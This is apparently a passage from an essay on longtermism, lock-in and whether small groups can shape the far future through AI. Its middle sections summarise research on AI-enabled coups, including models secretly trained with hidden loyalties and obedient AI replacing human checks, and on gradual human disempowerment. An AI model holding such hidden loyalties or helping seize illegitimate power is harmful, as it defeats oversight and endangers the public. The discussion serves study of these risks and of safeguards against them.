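If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government will still lose power eventually. Its chance of surviving 17 stages, or about 1.3 million years, is 17%, and its chance of surviving 27 stages, or about 1.3 billion years, is 6%. To have a real chance of never losing power, it must reduce the risk per stage quickly enough that the risks add up to a finite total. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 10% divided by the stage number, the government has a 74% chance of surviving ten stages but is certain to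 lose power eventually.

MacAskill gives good reasons to expect rulers to try to keep power. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with power, and rulers who expect to live for centuries have more to gain from keeping it. He mentions the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But within two more centuries the Catholic Church had lost much of northern Europe to the Reformation. Escape velocity requires each victory to make the next one easier, and destroying the Cathars had not made the Protestants easier to defeat.

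MacAskill's more hopeful example is the American founders. Their constitution helped liberal ideas survive and spread for more than two centuries, though it also protected slavery, which took a civil war to end. If the United States builds the first superintelligence and bases AGI-enforced institutions on those liberal ideas, the founders may have steered the very distant future in a direction they would have liked. That would have taken a lot of luck, since they could not have planned for AI.

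### How a small group could seize power

A small group would have the most influence if it used AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an important protection against this. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse or warn someone. If AI systems did these helpers' work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

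If each person involved has a 0.5% chance of exposing a plot, one that needs 1,000 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 95% chance. When OpenAI's board removed Altman, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, which a workforce of obedient AI systems would not have done.

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could openly replace people with AI systems that obey that leader instead of the law. Someone inside a developer could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and other institutions might then adopt those models without knowing about the loyalty. A small group could also have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy or cyberattacks. Short leads between companies give some protection against this third danger, but public tests can't measure models that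 a company keeps to itself.

The plotters would also face an alignment problem, because their AI systems would have to be loyal to them and not just appear loyal. After a coup, fewer people would be able to notice a mistake. An attempt to give one person absolute power could therefore give it to an AI system that nobody controlled.

Small groups can also put some of the safeguards in place. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and prevent any one person from directing the most capable systems. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already prohibits helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power. A rule like this could matter a great deal if it prevented a permanent dictatorship, although we might never know that it had. It would not stop someone who could secretly remove it from the training.

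### Why the effects might still wash out

Schwitzgebel thinks our decisions should give no weight to their effects a billion years from now. For an act today to make a difference then, a long chain of events has to hold together. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking every century, the chance that it survives ten million centuries is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. He also considers a case much more favorable to lasting influence, in which good values are somehow secured and the risk of losing them is only 1% per million years. Those values would have a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

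Both calculations assume a constant yearly risk, whereas in the doubling example the yearly risk kept falling and the chance of surviving a billion years was about 6%. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the yearly risk can keep falling or will stop at some minimum. MacAskill's mechanisms are all proposed ways to lower that risk, but even a small risk that nobody can remove would prevent permanent control. If the risk were one in a million each year, control would last a million years on average, which is extraordinary by historical standards but only a thousandth of Schwitzgebel's billion years.

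In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney examines how such risks affect the case for longtermism, the view that our effects on the very distant future should mainly guide us. He points out that a change makes a long-term difference only if it lasts and would not have happened later anyway. If someone else would have written a good law ten years later, writing it now gains ten years, however long the law survives. He models both kinds of failure as events that cancel an intervention's effect.

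If these events happen at a constant rate r per year, the effect lasts 1/r years on average. Halving r therefore doubles the total effect in a civilisation that stays the same size. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, so that its value grows with the cube of time. In a simplified version, the total effect is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by 16. A group's estimate of its own importance can then depend almost entirely on r, and nobody knows its value.

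Uncertainty about the rate makes this worse. Suppose there is a 99% chance that effects last 1,000 years on average and a 1% chance that they last a million. The expected duration is 10,990 years, and more than 90% of that comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney similarly finds that the case for longtermism looks strong if we are willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on those probabilities. Someone who thinks it is reckless to bet everything on a one-in-a-million chance can consistently reject the case for longtermism.

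To steer the transition, a group must also be able to predict the lasting effects of its actions. Tarsney notes that a person could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years, but this would benefit nobody. We have little evidence that people can predict changes that matter so far ahead. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within about five years, though it stayed somewhat above it.

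Schwitzgebel argues that we have no good way of telling which stories about the distant future to believe. To show how easily we can invent them, he makes up one in favour of nuclear war, which he doesn't recommend. Suppose that a war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14%.

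Schwitzgebel's example is a weaker objection to plans that work through a known mechanism. We have a fairly good idea of what a dictator would do with an army of loyal robots, and preventing that would benefit people alive at the time as well as later generations. Schwitzgebel himself supports work on AI risks because of its effects over the next few hundred years.

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher Thorstad takes a position between these two. He accepts that a cause that benefits the distant future is a good choice for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause. But he argues that the number of such decisions "thins out" quickly beyond cases like this. On that view, a few people who write the rules for military AI might have lasting influence, while most of their equally clever and hardworking colleagues would not.

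### An outcome that nobody chose

The future could also become fixed without anyone steering it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose control of society through many small decisions, each of which makes sense to the person making it. In this scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and later replace managers because human decisions are too slow. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Governments get their taxes from automated companies and their security from automated forces, so they have less reason to care what citizens want.

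This is Dafoe's argument about competition applied to human control, which competitors would have to give up to avoid falling behind. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The result might be very hard to reverse, because people would have lost the jobs, votes and military service that gave them bargaining power. As with other competitive pressures, an agreement among the main competitors would probably do more to prevent this than one developer's restraint.

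Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises this account for treating people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or status organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has harmed, and he doubts that the United States, Europe and China would all follow the same path.

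He is probably right that the change would not be smooth. It is less clear that conflict would change the outcome, because the machine-breakers lost, and he himself calls their direct effect short-lived. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, so people would lose that power if AI could do all the work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that automated security forces could contain a revolt.

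Jedlička replies that the reaction may come early. Many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may organise well, and people act on what they expect AI to do as well as on what it has already done. Fear of losing control could lead people to prevent that loss, much as fear of a bank's collapse can cause the collapse. Both accounts suggest that people can resist more effectively while the economy and the army still need them. A small group could help by preparing laws or agreements for that period, as the antislavery campaigners did with their bill.

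### Whether this is an unusually influential time

If lasting control is about to become possible, people alive now might have more influence over the future than anyone before or after them. MacAskill argued in 2019 that we should be very sceptical of this. He measured the influence of a time by how much good someone could do for the long-run future with extra resources they had to use then. Suppose civilisation could last a million centuries. If we start by treating each century as equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million, and we would need extremely strong evidence to overcome that. People also learn more over time, so a later generation might use the same resources better.

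The philosopher Toby Ord replied that we shouldn't treat all centuries alike. Extinction or lock-in can happen only once, and afterwards nobody has the same choice again. The decisive century is therefore more likely to come early in a long history than late in it. One way to express this is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events whose frequency we don't know. If something could have happened in each of n centuries but didn't, the rule gives it this chance of happening in the next one:

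1 / (n + 2)

The table compares the two starting points. For simplicity, we assume that the most influential century is the one in which lock-in happens. The last column shows the chance that ours is that century, given evidence that is 100 times as likely if it is than if it isn't.

| Starting assumption | Chance before the evidence | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| A million centuries, all equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
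| Laplace's rule, with 3,000 centuries since our species appeared | 1 in 3,002 | 3% |
| Laplace's rule, with 100 centuries since farming began | 1 in 102 | 50% |

The same evidence can therefore leave one person almost certain that this isn't the decisive century and another undecided. Ord's approach seems better suited to an event that can happen only once, but it doesn't specify when to start counting. Lock-in was presumably impossible for hunter-gatherers, which favours starting later and so giving this century a higher chance of being decisive. But starting as late as the first computers comes close to assuming that it is.

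Some evidence that our time is unusual doesn't depend on forecasts about AI. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times as large, while our galaxy contains only about 10⁶⁹ atoms. Growth at today's rate can therefore last for only a small part of any long history. But growth has been unusually fast since the nineteenth century, and the fact that a lot is changing doesn't show that anyone can control the result.

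In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. For a small group to have lasting influence, AGI would also have to make lasting control possible, somebody would have to use it that way or come close, and the group would have to be able to affect the result in a direction it could foresee. If each of these three steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance by 2100 would be about 11%. The 50% figures are invented, but an 11% chance would be far above one in a million and still much too low to assume that the group would have lasting influence.

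A group has to compare acting now with saving its money for later. The next few decades matter more to that choice than the next million centuries, so the group doesn't need to know whether this is the most influential century of all. Waiting could let it learn which interventions work. But its savings would be useless if somebody else had already settled the outcome, and they might also lose their value or pass to people with different aims.
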